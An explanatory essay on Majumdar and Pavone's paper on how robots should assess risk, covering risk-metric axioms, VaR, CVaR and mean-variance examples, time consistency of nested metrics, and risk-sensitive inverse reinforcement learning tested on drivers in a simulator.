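# Majumdar and Pavone on how a robot should assess risk

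## What does it mean for a robot to assess risk, and what is wrong with the usual measures?

A robot assesses risk when it compares plans whose costs it cannot know before it acts. In their survey *Risk-Aware Robotics*, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) describe a rescue robot in a cramped space with poor visibility. It can follow its planned route and perhaps get stuck, or look for another way round and lose time that the victim may not have. Each choice has a spread of possible costs, some more likely than others. To compare the choices, the robot's software needs a rule that turns each spread into a single number.

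In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) asked which rule a robot should use to assess risk, a question they thought roboticists had largely neglected. Using a method from mathematical finance, they wrote down axioms that any sensible rule should obey and worked out which rules satisfy them. Six axioms single out a family of rules, the best known of which is Conditional Value at Risk. The case for using axioms rests on the faults they found in the measures that robots already used.

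Anirudha Majumdar did the work as a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford and then joined Princeton, where he is now an associate professor. He also co-directs the university's robotics initiative, according to Princeton Engineering's *Majumdar and Wissa are leading growth in ‘humanity-driven robotics’* (2026). Marco Pavone directs Stanford's Autonomous Systems Laboratory. He is also a vice president of research at NVIDIA, according to his company profile, *Marco Pavone*.

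Majumdar and Pavone wrote the paper to start a debate, for the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of the International Symposium on Robotics Research (ISRR), held in Puerto Varas, Chile, in December 2017. The call for papers, ISRR's *Paper Submission*, asked for short pieces from outside the mainstream that would provoke discussion. Wright (2017), in *Blue Sky Ideas Conference Track held at International Symposium on Robotics Research*, reported that authors had five minutes to pitch an idea before a half-hour panel discussion with the audience. Majumdar and Pavone's was one of fifteen papers and did not win a prize. The format partly explains why they pose a numbered question to the reader every few pages and leave several of them open. Springer published the ten-page conference version in 2020, in the proceedings catalogued in dblp's *18th ISRR 2017*. Majumdar and Pavone had already posted an extended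 version on the preprint server arXiv in October 2017. The extended version is the better one to read, because the short one leaves out one of the two main counterexamples and most of the mathematics.

### A deposit for every robot

The formal set-up starts with a finite list of things that might happen while the robot operates, each with a probability and a cost. The cost the robot will incur depends on which outcome occurs, so it is a random variable, called the *cost random variable* and written Z. A *risk metric* is any rule ρ that turns Z into a single number ρ(Z). This definition alone doesn't make one rule better than another. Even a rule that takes the lowest possible cost and ignores the other outcomes counts as a risk metric.

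To give the number a meaning, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a government office called the Robot Certification Agency. Suppose someone wants to send a driverless car from one city to another. The trip will use fuel and time, wear out parts and possibly end in a crash. Before the car may leave, the agency demands a deposit large enough to satisfy it that the owner can cover the trip's eventual cost. The paper defines the risk, ρ(Z), as the size of this deposit. An agency indifferent to risk would ask for the average cost, and a very cautious one would ask for the largest possible cost.

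The paper assumes that all costs are monetary, an assumption it labels A0, because a deposit only makes sense in money. This is restrictive because control engineers routinely penalise robots in other units, such as the square of the distance from a target path. Using money lets people argue about whether a given deposit is reasonable, and an insurer could use the same figure. But someone has to put a sum on every harm. The paper's examples are fuel, time, wear and repairs after an accident, for which there are invoices. It does not say what amount the agency should use for an injured pedestrian.

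The agency is an illustration. In practice, the robot's own planning software would compute ρ for each available plan and choose the one with the lowest value.

### Four measures on one example

In an example from the extended version, a robot must choose between two plans, and three outcomes are possible, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first plan, Z, has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 in those outcomes. The second, Z′, has a cost of 1 in the first outcome, 1.99 in the second and 10 billion in the third, so nobody sensible would choose it.

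*Expected cost* is the probability-weighted average of the possible costs. For Z it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, and for Z′ it is a little over 2 billion. The *worst case* is the largest possible cost, which is 3 for Z and 10 billion for Z′.

*Value at Risk* (VaR) needs a level α, which says how much probability one is prepared to leave out of account. It is the smallest cost that the robot exceeds with probability at most α:

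VaR at level α = the smallest z for which P(Z > z) ≤ α

When α = 0.3, plan Z has a VaR of 2, because it costs more than 1 with probability 0.6, which is above the 0.3 limit, and more than 2 with probability 0.2, which is within it. The same calculation gives Z′ a VaR of 1.99.

*Conditional Value at Risk* (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. Majumdar and Pavone describe it as a measure of "how bad is bad". For Z, the worst 30 per cent of cases consists of the full 0.2 probability of a cost of 3, plus 0.1 taken from the probability of a cost of 2. The average is (0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.3, or about 2.67. For Z′ it is about 6.67 billion. The formal definition is equivalent and averages the VaR over every level between 0 and α. At α = 1, CVaR covers the whole distribution and equals the expected cost. As α shrinks towards 0, CVaR rises towards the worst-case cost.

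Akella and colleagues give the common shorthand that CVaR is the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. This agrees with CVaR for a smooth distribution but can differ from it when costs are discrete. For plan Z, the shorthand would give 2.33 because it counts the full 0.4 probability of a cost of 2, although only a quarter of that probability belongs in the worst 30 per cent.

| Risk metric | Plan Z | Plan Z′ | Plan with the lower score |
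|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1.8 | about 2 billion | Z |
| Worst case | 3 | 10 billion | Z |
| VaR (α = 0.3) | 2 | 1.99 | Z′ |
| CVaR (α = 0.3) | about 2.67 | about 6.67 billion | Z |

A robot that ranks plans by VaR would accept a one-in-five chance of ruin to save a hundredth of a unit, because VaR depends on how likely the cost is to exceed a cut-off, not on how far beyond the cut-off it may go. The VaR of Z′ would still be 1.99 if the 10 billion were 3 or 10 trillion.

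With a stricter level, anywhere below α = 0.2, the VaR of Z′ jumps to 10 billion and the robot picks the safe plan. But an engineer who sets α at 0.01 has the same problem with a disaster whose probability is 0.009. Plain averaging also leads to the safe plan in this example, so the example is an argument against VaR but not for preferring CVaR to the mean.

### Limits on the probability of failure

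Many roboticists use VaR under another name, the *chance constraint*, which sets a threshold and caps the probability of crossing it. In *CC-VPSTO*, Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2024) plan motions for a robot arm that must reach across a conveyor belt while a box moves unpredictably along it. Their planner looks for a fast path that keeps the probability of a collision below a chosen limit. Pavone had himself worked with Ono and colleagues on a planning algorithm for chance constraints, in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*.

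A chance constraint is equivalent to a bound on VaR, since the VaR of a plan at level α is at most c exactly when the probability of a cost above c is at most α. Chance constraints therefore also ignore how far a cost exceeds c. Suppose the robot in the example is allowed at most a 0.3 chance of a cost above 2. Both plans satisfy the constraint because each has a 0.2 chance of failure, and the constraint does not distinguish a cost of 3 from a cost of 10 billion.

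Majumdar and Pavone do not object to chance constraints where failure is a yes-or-no matter, and there it hardly matters whether a robot limits the probability of failure or the CVaR. If a collision scores 1 and a clear run scores 0, and the probability p of a collision is no greater than α, then the CVaR at level α is p/α. With α = 0.05, requiring a CVaR of at most 0.2 is the same as requiring a collision probability of at most 0.01, so the cap on CVaR is a tighter chance constraint. The two kinds of constraint differ once failures vary in severity, as they do for a car, where a scraped bumper and a high-speed impact are both collisions. Brudermüller and colleagues take this into account by offering their method for settings in which violations are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

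### The average and the worst case

Most of the field uses expected cost by default. Majumdar and Pavone think its main attraction is mathematical convenience, and they ask whether a passenger would be happy to ride in a driverless car after hearing that its average behaviour is not to crash. The question is effective but a little unfair. A car's average behaviour can be crash-free while its average cost is enormous, because a high enough cost for a crash dominates the average even when crashes are rare, as happened with plan Z′.

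To see the mean and CVaR clearly disagree, one needs a loss that is rare and moderately large. In an invented example, one plan loses 10 for certain, while the other has a 1 per cent chance of losing 900 and otherwise loses nothing. The expected losses are 10 and 9, so a robot that minimises the mean takes the gamble. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of the sure plan is still 10, but that of the gamble is 180, because its worst 5 per cent consists of the 1 per cent chance of losing 900 and a 4 per cent chance of losing nothing. A robot that minimises CVaR therefore chooses the sure plan, and would do so at any α below 0.9.

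Which robot is right depends on who bears the loss. An owner with ten thousand such robots, whose accidents are independent of one another, can expect about a hundred accidents and a total bill near 90,000, or 9 per robot. The average is then close to what the gamble will actually cost, and paying 10 each time wastes money. Someone with one robot and no insurance will pay either nothing or 900, not the average of 9. Majumdar and Pavone accept expected cost where the distribution of costs has no long tail.

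An engineer can also build caution into an average by changing the costs. Squaring them in the invented example makes the averages 100 and 8,100, which reverses the choice. Majumdar and Pavone warn that this easily turns into "cost function hacking", because the engineer has no rule for choosing to square the costs rather than cube them, and a careless choice can produce irrational behaviour. CVaR also has a parameter to set, α, but its effect can be explained in a sentence. Majumdar and Pavone add that averaging a transformed cost is a poor model of people, who in experiments also avoid gambles whose odds they do not know. This counts against using the method for robots only if robots should share that aversion.

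There is some evidence that hand-adjusted objectives go wrong in practice. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications in which researchers trained driving software by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding it for what it did. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and the usual aim is to maximise its expected total. In 13 of the 19, the designers had added rewards or penalties for particular driving habits, as well as for the outcomes they wanted. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving erratically. The review shows how easily a reasonable-looking adjustment can reward the wrong thing, but it supports Majumdar and Pavone's warning only indirectly, because designers often add such terms to speed up learning rather than to make a car cautious.

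The worst case, by contrast, can make a robot too cautious. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose only aim is never to crash would never leave the garage. Akella and colleagues similarly point out that a rescue robot that plans for the worst may find no acceptable path through the rubble. The problem is worse with the bell-shaped noise that engineers often assume for sensors and motors. Such noise has no largest value, so, as Brudermüller and colleagues observe, it may be impossible to satisfy a constraint for every possible disturbance. The worst case also ignores probability. In the invented example, the worst case of the gamble would still be 900 if the accident happened once in a billion runs. Majumdar and Pavone still allow worst-case reasoning for low-level control, such as keeping a robot on a path it has already planned.

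The average and the worst case both satisfy all six of the paper's axioms. The complaint against them is that they are the two extremes, and most robots need a level of caution in between.

### When good luck counts as risk

One popular compromise, the *mean-variance* metric, takes the average and adds a penalty for spread. Its formula is E[Z] + β × Var[Z], where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean and β sets how heavily spread counts. Akella and colleagues trace it to Harry Markowitz's model of investment portfolios. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which a robot using this metric makes a plain mistake, which is a stronger objection than any they raise against the mean.

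Suppose four disturbances are equally likely. Under one controller the robot's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and under the other they are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's cost is lower in one case and equal in the rest, so there is no reason to prefer the second. But if the robot minimizes the mean cost plus β times the variance, with β = 1, the first scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and the second 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375, so it picks the second. Raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 adds 0.25 to the mean but takes 0.5625 off the variance.

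Lowering β below 4/9 would correct the ranking in this case, but every positive β produces the same error in some other case. Suppose β is 0.1 and the robot must choose between a bill that is sure to be 100 and a coin toss between bills of 100 and 50 (again an invented case). The coin toss has a mean of 75 and a variance of 625, so it scores 137.5, while the sure bill scores 100. The robot therefore pays the full 100 rather than accept an even chance of paying half.

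## Which rules should a risk metric obey, in one decision and over many?

The mean-variance metric fails because it violates monotonicity, the first of six axioms Majumdar and Pavone propose. They defend each axiom by asking what deposit a sensible Robot Certification Agency would demand.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A plan that never costs more never needs a larger deposit |
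| A2 Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A fixed fee of c adds exactly c |
| A3 Positive homogeneity | ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for λ ≥ 0 | If every cost doubles, so does the deposit |
| A4 Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together need no more than their separate deposits combined |
| A5 Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ never move in opposite directions | Robots whose costs rise and fall together get no discount |
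| A6 Law invariance | If Z and Z′ have the same distribution, ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) | Only the costs and their probabilities matter, not which outcome brings which cost |

A1 and A2 hardly need defending. A2 also gives the deposit a precise meaning, since subtracting ρ(Z) from every possible cost reduces the risk to zero.

Majumdar and Pavone justify A3 as a change of units, since a robot's choices should not depend on whether its costs are in dollars or cents. But a formula that violates A3 can still give the same choices in either unit, as long as the engineer converts its parameters too. The real effect of A3 is to rule out a deposit that grows faster than the losses. An owner who could absorb a loss of 100 but would go bankrupt at 1,000 has a reason to want such a deposit, so A3 is more open to dispute than Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge.

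### Two robots, one deposit

A4 rewards diversification. Suppose two robots fail independently, each with a 4 per cent chance of a cost of 100. At α = 0.05, the VaR of each robot is 0, because its chance of failure is within the 5 per cent that VaR leaves out. But the chance that at least one fails is 7.84 per cent, so the VaR of the pair is 100. If the agency used VaR, an owner could avoid the deposit by registering the robots separately.

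The CVaR of each robot is 80. For the pair, the worst 5 per cent of cases consists of 0.16 per cent in which both fail, at a cost of 200, and 4.84 per cent in which one fails, at a cost of 100. The average cost over these cases, which is the pair's CVaR, is 103.2, well below the 160 total for the two separate deposits. If a shared fault always disabled both robots at once, which is the case A5 covers, the pair would have a 4 per cent chance of costing 200 and a CVaR of exactly 160.

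A4 applies only when the joint cost is the sum of the separate costs. Two robots in one warehouse can also run into each other, so the agency could reasonably ask for more than the two deposits combined.

Majumdar and Pavone are themselves unsure whether A4 and A5 suit low-level control. They imagine a humanoid robot whose cost has two parts, one for leaning its torso away from the vertical and one for letting its gaze drift off a target. The robot can't do these jobs separately, so it is unclear what the sum of two separate deposits would mean. They leave open whether to drop or replace the two axioms for such control, but say the other four arguably apply to any robot. This doubt affects their case against VaR, because A4 is the only axiom that VaR fails.

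### Which metrics pass

The paper lists the axioms that seven metrics satisfy:

| Risk metric | Satisfies, according to Majumdar and Pavone |
|---|---|
| CVaR | A1–A6 |
| Expected cost | A1–A6 |
| Worst case | A1–A6 |
| Standard semi-deviation | A1–A4, A6 |
| VaR | A1–A3, A5, A6 |
| Entropic risk | A1, A2, A6 |
| Mean-variance | A6 (in fact A2 and A6) |

The last row of the original table wrongly lists the mean-variance metric as violating A2. The metric satisfies A2 because adding a constant c to every cost raises the mean by c and leaves the variance unchanged. The error doesn't affect the argument, which depends on the metric violating A1.

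The standard semi-deviation metric adds a penalty to the mean for spread above the mean only. *Entropic risk*, which control engineers have long used, is (1/γ) ln E[exp(γZ)], where a larger γ means more caution. It fails A3. With γ = 0.01, a 4 per cent chance of losing 100 scores about 6.6, but increasing the loss tenfold to 1,000 increases the score roughly a hundredfold, to about 678.

Expected cost and worst-case cost both satisfy all the axioms, so the axioms give no reason to prefer CVaR to the mean. Majumdar and Pavone could have excluded the mean with a seventh axiom requiring the deposit for any uncertain cost to exceed its average, but they did not propose one. They prefer CVaR because they are concerned with the tail of the distribution. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, share that concern and object that the mean ignores every other feature of the distribution.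 They conclude that the right measure depends on the application, a more modest position than proposing one set of axioms for all robots.

### What the axioms amount to

A *coherent* risk metric is one that satisfies A1 to A4. Any such metric has the form

ρ(Z) = the maximum of E_p[Z] over all distributions p in a set P

The set P is the *risk envelope*, a closed, convex set of probability distributions over the outcomes. The agency acts as if it distrusted the stated probabilities, worked out the expected cost under every distribution in P and demanded the highest figure. Anyone who accepts the four axioms therefore accepts a rule that also guards against errors in the probabilities.

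For CVaR, the envelope contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/α times its original probability. Plan Z from the earlier example costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. When α = 0.3, the probability of the cost of 3 can rise from 0.2 to at most 0.667. The worst distribution in the envelope uses that maximum and puts the remaining 0.333 on the cost of 2. Its expected cost is 2.67, the same as the CVaR found earlier. When α = 1, the envelope contains only the original distribution, so CVaR equals the mean cost.

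Adding A6 restricts the envelope, which is sometimes undesirable. Suppose two outcomes each have a stated probability of 0.5, but an engineer suspects that the first could be as likely as 0.8. A plan that costs 1 in the first outcome and 10 in the second has a worst expected cost of 5.5. A plan with those costs swapped has a worst expected cost of 8.2. A6 requires equal scores for the two plans, so a robot that obeys it can't be more careful about hazards whose probabilities it knows less well.

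A *distortion* risk metric satisfies all six axioms, and Majumdar and Pavone give its general form as a weighted average of CVaRs:

ρ(Z) = ∫ CVaR_α(Z) ν(dα)

Here ν spreads a total weight of 1 over the levels α between 0 and 1. Putting half the weight on α = 1 and half on α = 0.3 gives plan Z a score of 2.23, midway between its mean of 1.8 and its CVaR of 2.67. A CVaR is never below the mean, so a weighted average of CVaRs isn't either. This is why a distortion metric can't wrongly rank the plan with a one-in-five chance of losing 10 billion as the better one, as VaR does.

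A mixture of CVaR and the mean can be better than CVaR alone. Of the two controllers compared earlier, one has four equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other has 2, 2, 3 and 4. At α = 0.5, both have a CVaR of 3.5, because they differ only outside the tail that CVaR measures. CVaR still satisfies A1, which forbids ranking the better controller lower but allows a tie. Averaging CVaR equally with the mean gives 3 and 3.125, which ranks the first controller as better. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, show that mixing in any positive share of the mean breaks such ties correctly.

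The weighted-average result needs a condition that Majumdar and Pavone leave out. They assume a finite list of outcomes, but Shapiro and Pichler give the corresponding formula for law-invariant coherent metrics only where any event can be split into less likely ones. On a short list, A6 may rule out nothing. Suppose two outcomes have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and the envelope lets the first have any probability from 0.4 to 0.9. No two different plans have the same distribution, so A6 holds automatically, and the other five axioms hold too. Yet a cost of 100 scores 90 if it falls in the first outcome and 60 if it falls in the second, so the less likely loss is rated riskier. This can't happen with a weighted average of CVaRs. The problem disappears if the same rule must also cover a continuous range of outcomes.

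A metric that responds to rare, large costs can also be distorted by errors in the data. Shapiro and Li (2026) proved in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough cost can move a law-invariant coherent metric by any amount, again on a space without indivisible outcomes. VaR hardly moves if that probability is well below α, as in the 10-billion example. This is a flaw if the rare disaster is real, because the robot's score should react to it, but an advantage if the disaster is a faulty entry in a log.

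### Decisions in sequence

A driverless car makes many decisions during a trip and learns as it goes, so Majumdar and Pavone add two requirements. Under the *local property*, the robot's best decision in its current state must not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. Shapiro (2008) called this time consistency in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, but Majumdar and Pavone use that name for a condition on the risk scores. Suppose two plans have the same costs up to some later step, and from there the robot will rate the first no riskier than the second, whatever situation it is in. If its scores are *time consistent*, it also rates the first plan no riskier now.

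CVaR applied to the total cost of a trip fails this test. In an invented example with α = 2/3, the robot first enters one of two equally likely states. The equally likely costs are 12, −12 and −12 in the first state, and 2, −2 and −2 in the second. A negative cost is a gain. The worst two-thirds of cases average 0 in both states (12 and −12 in the first, 2 and −2 in the second). But at the start there are six equally likely costs, and the worst four (12, 2, −2 and −2) average 2.5.

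If the robot can avoid the gamble by accepting a sure cost of 1, it does so at the start, because it scores the gamble at 2.5. But it can calculate in advance that in either state it would score the gamble at 0 and prefer it to the sure cost.

The reversal happens because the worst four costs include only one from the first state but all three from the second. At the start, the robot in effect judges the first state by the worst third of its costs and the second by the average of all its costs. Once it knows which state it is in, it uses the worst two-thirds. Shapiro and Pichler show that one can reconcile the scores by letting α vary, here to 1/3 in the first state and 1 in the second. But the right α for one state then depends on costs in the other, which can no longer occur, so this repair conflicts with the local property. Shapiro and Pichler also warn that one can make any problem look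 time consistent by tailoring the later standards to it. Shapiro and Li show how to do this for any plan that no alternative beats in every case, and acknowledge that the resulting metrics depend on the plan.

### Nesting one-step metrics

Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying a distortion metric one step at a time. If Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_N are the costs at successive steps, the risk at the start is

Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + … + ρ_{N−1}(Z_N)…))

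The calculation runs backwards. In each state the robot might reach just before the end, a one-step metric turns the uncertain final cost into a number. The robot adds that number to the cost of reaching the state, then applies the metric again one step earlier. In the example, both states score 0, so the nested score at the start is also 0, which removes the conflict. *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time* (Cheridito and Kupper, 2010) proved that in discrete time every time-consistent metric in their monetary class is a composition of this kind, so few other solutions are possible.

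The backward calculation also yields a plan that stays optimal as the robot carries it out, though other plans with the same nested score may not. Shapiro and Pichler give a worst-case example with two branches, where the lowest possible costs are 1 and 4. A plan that costs 2 in the first branch and 4 in the second still has a worst case of 4, so it counts as optimal at the start even though the robot could do better in the first branch. Nested CVaR can also count such plans as optimal, because lower costs outside the tail don't reduce CVaR.

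The greater difficulty is interpreting the nested score. Suppose a robot loses 100 only if two faults occur in succession, each with a 4 per cent chance. The loss then has a 0.16 per cent chance overall, so at α = 0.05 the CVaR of the total cost is 3.2. The nested score is 80 after the first fault, and 64 at the start, which is the CVaR of a 4 per cent chance of 80. If the loss required a third such fault, the CVaR of the total cost would be 0.128 and the nested score would be 51.2. Under nesting, α = 0.05 no longer refers to the worst twentieth of trips, and its meaning depends on how many steps the engineer divides the trip into. The nested score is also not always the more cautious one, as the fall from 2.5 to 0 in the earlier example shows.

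Majumdar and Pavone admit that the nested number is harder to interpret than a single metric of the total cost, and they ask whether the tension between time consistency and interpretability is avoidable. Shapiro and Pichler interpret each one-step metric as the price of insurance for the next period. In the two-fault case, 64 is today's price for cover that pays out 80 if the first fault occurs, and the 80 then buys cover against the loss of 100. This gives the number a clear meaning, but it suits an owner who renews the insurance at every step better than one who leaves a single deposit with the agency.

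### Only the mean and the worst case

Part of the answer to their question was already in the mathematical literature. The difficulty shows up when the six costs from the example fall into different groups:

| Possible costs in the two states | Scores in the two states | CVaR of the total cost | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| {12, −12, −12} and {2, −2, −2} | 0 and 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| {12, 2, −2} and {−2, −12, −12} | 7 and −7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

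The total cost has the same distribution in both rows, but the nested score differs. The nested metric violates A6 even though each one-step metric satisfies it.

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that this is not unique to CVaR. They assume that new, continuously distributed randomness arrives at every step. They consider metrics that satisfy A1 and A2, give a guaranteed cost of zero a score of zero, and give any possible loss a positive score, however unlikely the loss. If such a metric is time consistent and its score at the start depends only on the distribution of the total cost, it must be entropic risk for some γ or one of its two limits. Entropic risk becomes the expected cost as γ approaches 0 and the worst case as γ grows without limit. Of these metrics, only the two limits are coherent.

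Kupper and Schachermayer assumed an endless series of steps, but *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) showed that two are enough. For finite trees of scenarios, Shapiro's *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2012) had already shown that a nesting of law-invariant coherent metrics can itself be law invariant only for the mean or the worst case. Weighting the two states' averages by the states' probabilities gives the overall average, and the larger of their worst costs is the overall worst cost. But averaging over the worst part of each state, and then across states, generally does not give the average over the worst part of the whole.

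So if Majumdar and Pavone applied their six axioms to the cost of a whole trip and also required time consistency, only the two metrics they consider too extreme would remain. If an interpretable score must depend only on the distribution of the total cost, the tension they ask about is unavoidable for every coherent metric between those two. An engineer could avoid it by using entropic risk, but that would mean giving up A3 and A4 and accepting deposits that can grow much faster than the losses.

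Beiglböck and colleagues suggest relaxing A6 instead. Their *adapted law invariance* requires two plans to have equal scores only if they match both in their distribution of costs and in how information about those costs arrives. Nested CVaR satisfies this condition, under which the two rows of the table count as different risks. They are different for someone who buys insurance one period at a time, because the price of the next policy depends on what is known by then. But an owner who pays a single bill at the end faces the same six amounts with the same probabilities in both rows, and could reasonably ask why the deposit is 0 in one and 3.5 in the other.

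## Can a robot learn how cautious to be by watching people?

The axioms allow risk metrics ranging from the mean to the worst case, so an engineer still has to decide how cautious a robot should be. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning this from people by watching how someone acts when the outcome is uncertain, then working out which risk metric would lead to those actions.

The idea extends *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Given a recording of a driver, an IRL program looks for costs that would make the recorded driving the best choice, such as a cost for arriving late or for following the car in front too closely. These costs also apply on roads the driver never took, unlike a record of steering movements. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces two uses of IRL, modelling how people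 and animals learn and giving an artificial agent a goal, to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people minimise expected cost. If a driver hangs far back because she fears a sudden stop, the program can explain her behaviour only as a dislike of small gaps. That mistake leads to wrong predictions when conditions change. For example, the program would predict that she still hangs back behind a car she knows will not brake, when she would actually move closer.

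### Two urns

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, which Majumdar, Singh and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2017, questions the standard assumption with a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. When a red ball pays $10, most people draw from the urn with the known mix. When a black ball pays $10 instead, they choose the same urn.

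No single estimate of the unknown mix explains both choices. If people avoid that urn when red wins because they think fewer than half its balls are red, they should prefer it when black wins. How much people value $10 doesn't explain the choices either, because both urns offer the same prize.

A range of estimates explains both choices. Suppose someone thinks the share of red balls could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent and values each bet by its lowest expected payout. A bet on the unknown urn is worth $4 whichever colour wins, and a bet on the known one is worth $5. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) resolves the puzzle with a range from 0 to 100 per cent, but any range that extends to both sides of 50 per cent works. Such a range is a risk envelope, so a coherent risk metric can represent a dislike of unknown odds.

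### Ruling out probabilities

Majumdar and colleagues assume that a person picks the action with the lowest worst-case expected cost over an unknown set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope. The program starts with every probability distribution over the outcomes and uses each observed action to rule some out.

In an invented example, following closely carries a penalty of 40 if the car ahead brakes and 0 otherwise, while hanging back always carries a penalty of 15. A driver scores following closely at 40p, where p is the highest probability of braking in her envelope. She will follow closely only if 40p is at most 15, so if she does, p is at most 0.375, and the program deletes every distribution that gives braking a higher probability.

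Hanging back is less informative. It shows that the driver's envelope includes some probability of at least 0.375, but any particular distribution could still belong to the envelope, so the program can't delete any of them.

Real drivers choose among many gaps, which reveals more. Suppose each metre of gap carries a penalty of 4 and, if the car ahead brakes, there is a further penalty equal to the square of the gap's shortfall from 10 metres. At a gap of 6 metres, dropping back would reduce the braking penalty at a rate of 8 per metre. If a driver stays there, this reduction, multiplied by the highest probability she allows for braking, must equal the 4 per metre that dropping back would add. That probability is therefore 0.5. At 2 metres the braking penalty would fall at 16 per metre, so for a driver who stays there the probability is 0.25. The published method does the same kind of calculation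 for many outcomes at once, using linear programming, a standard technique that computers carry out quickly.

As long as the person chooses optimally, the distributions that remain always include the true envelope. A larger envelope never gives a lower risk score, so with little data the program errs towards too much caution.

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) extended the method and proved that its predictions eventually become exact. The proof covers single decisions with known costs that are strictly convex in the action, and it assumes endless examples from all over a region of situations. It doesn't guarantee that the method finds the right envelope, because different envelopes can lead to the same actions.

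If the costs are also unknown, we can't tell from a single choice whether a person is treating braking as likely or its consequences as bad. In the two-choice example, a braking cost of 30 instead of 40 would raise the limit from 0.375 to 0.5. Singh and colleagues assume that the cost is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as distance and relative speed, and look for weights and probabilities that fit many actions at once.

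### Looking further ahead

Driving is a series of such choices. Majumdar and colleagues divide it into a "prepare" phase before each change in the lead car's behaviour and a "react" phase after it. Only one possible change happens each time, so the program has to work out how the driver would have reacted to the others. This is fairly easy if she plans only one change ahead, because nothing remains uncertain once that change has happened.

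Singh and colleagues let the driver plan for two changes and assess risk with a nested metric. Each unseen reaction then involves another choice under uncertainty, and that choice depends on the envelope the program is meant to find. The conditions for an optimal choice are no longer linear in the unknowns, and pruning becomes too hard to compute.

They therefore switched to *maximum likelihood*, which selects the envelope and cost weights that make the recorded actions most probable. They assumed that people usually, but not always, choose lower-risk actions. To keep the calculation manageable, they fixed the directions of the envelope's sides and learned only where each side lies. They also limited each driver's options to 15 short sequences of steering and acceleration for the first stage and 5 for the second.

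Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the switch gives up two guarantees. The estimate may no longer contain the true envelope, and they have no proof that its predictions converge to the person's actions. In return, the new method tolerates mistakes by the person. Pruning can't restore a distribution it has deleted, so one careless move can permanently spoil the estimate. Majumdar and colleagues warn that a driver who changes style halfway through would cause the same problem.

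### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested the new version on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each had to follow an erratic lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car randomly carried on, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After about a minute of practice, they drove for a minute to provide training data and another to test the predictions. The researchers also trained a risk-neutral model, which learned its own cost weights but averaged costs using the true probabilities.

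The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better for all ten drivers. Over 51 test segments, its error was 2.6 to 22.0 per cent lower, with an average reduction of about 10.6 per cent. The model had not seen the test driving before, so these gains do not simply reflect a more flexible model's closer fit to its training data. However, all ten drivers faced the same sequence of manoeuvres, so the result may partly depend on that sequence.

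The gain was largest for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back and acted as if the probability of braking was roughly 0.5 to 0.85. It was smallest for a driver who stayed about three lengths back and whose envelope showed no clear bias. The two models learned similar cost weights for the cautious driver, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the envelope.

Even for that driver, the risk-neutral model did clearly better at four moments. At two of them, the risk-sensitive model predicted braking too early. Singh and colleagues attribute this to slight overfitting and say that more training data would narrow the range of probabilities for braking. They add that the cars were five or six lengths apart each time, so little was at stake. At one moment when the cars were close, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking, while the risk-neutral model predicted that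 the driver would move even closer.

The choice of comparison model is a more serious weakness. The participants had to guess the probabilities, but the risk-neutral model used the true ones. A driver who believed that the lead car braked 60 per cent of the time, and minimised expected cost on that belief, would also look cautious. A fairer comparison model would learn one set of probabilities for each driver and minimise expected cost using them. Singh and colleagues do not report such a test, so it is unclear how much of their improvement reflects aversion to risk rather than mistaken beliefs.

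Testing ten people is enough to show that drivers differ in ways the risk-neutral model misses, but not to estimate how common each driving style is. The drivers couldn't get hurt, and they were told to follow closely. A minute of test driving is also too short to establish whether someone would be as cautious a week later or on a real road.

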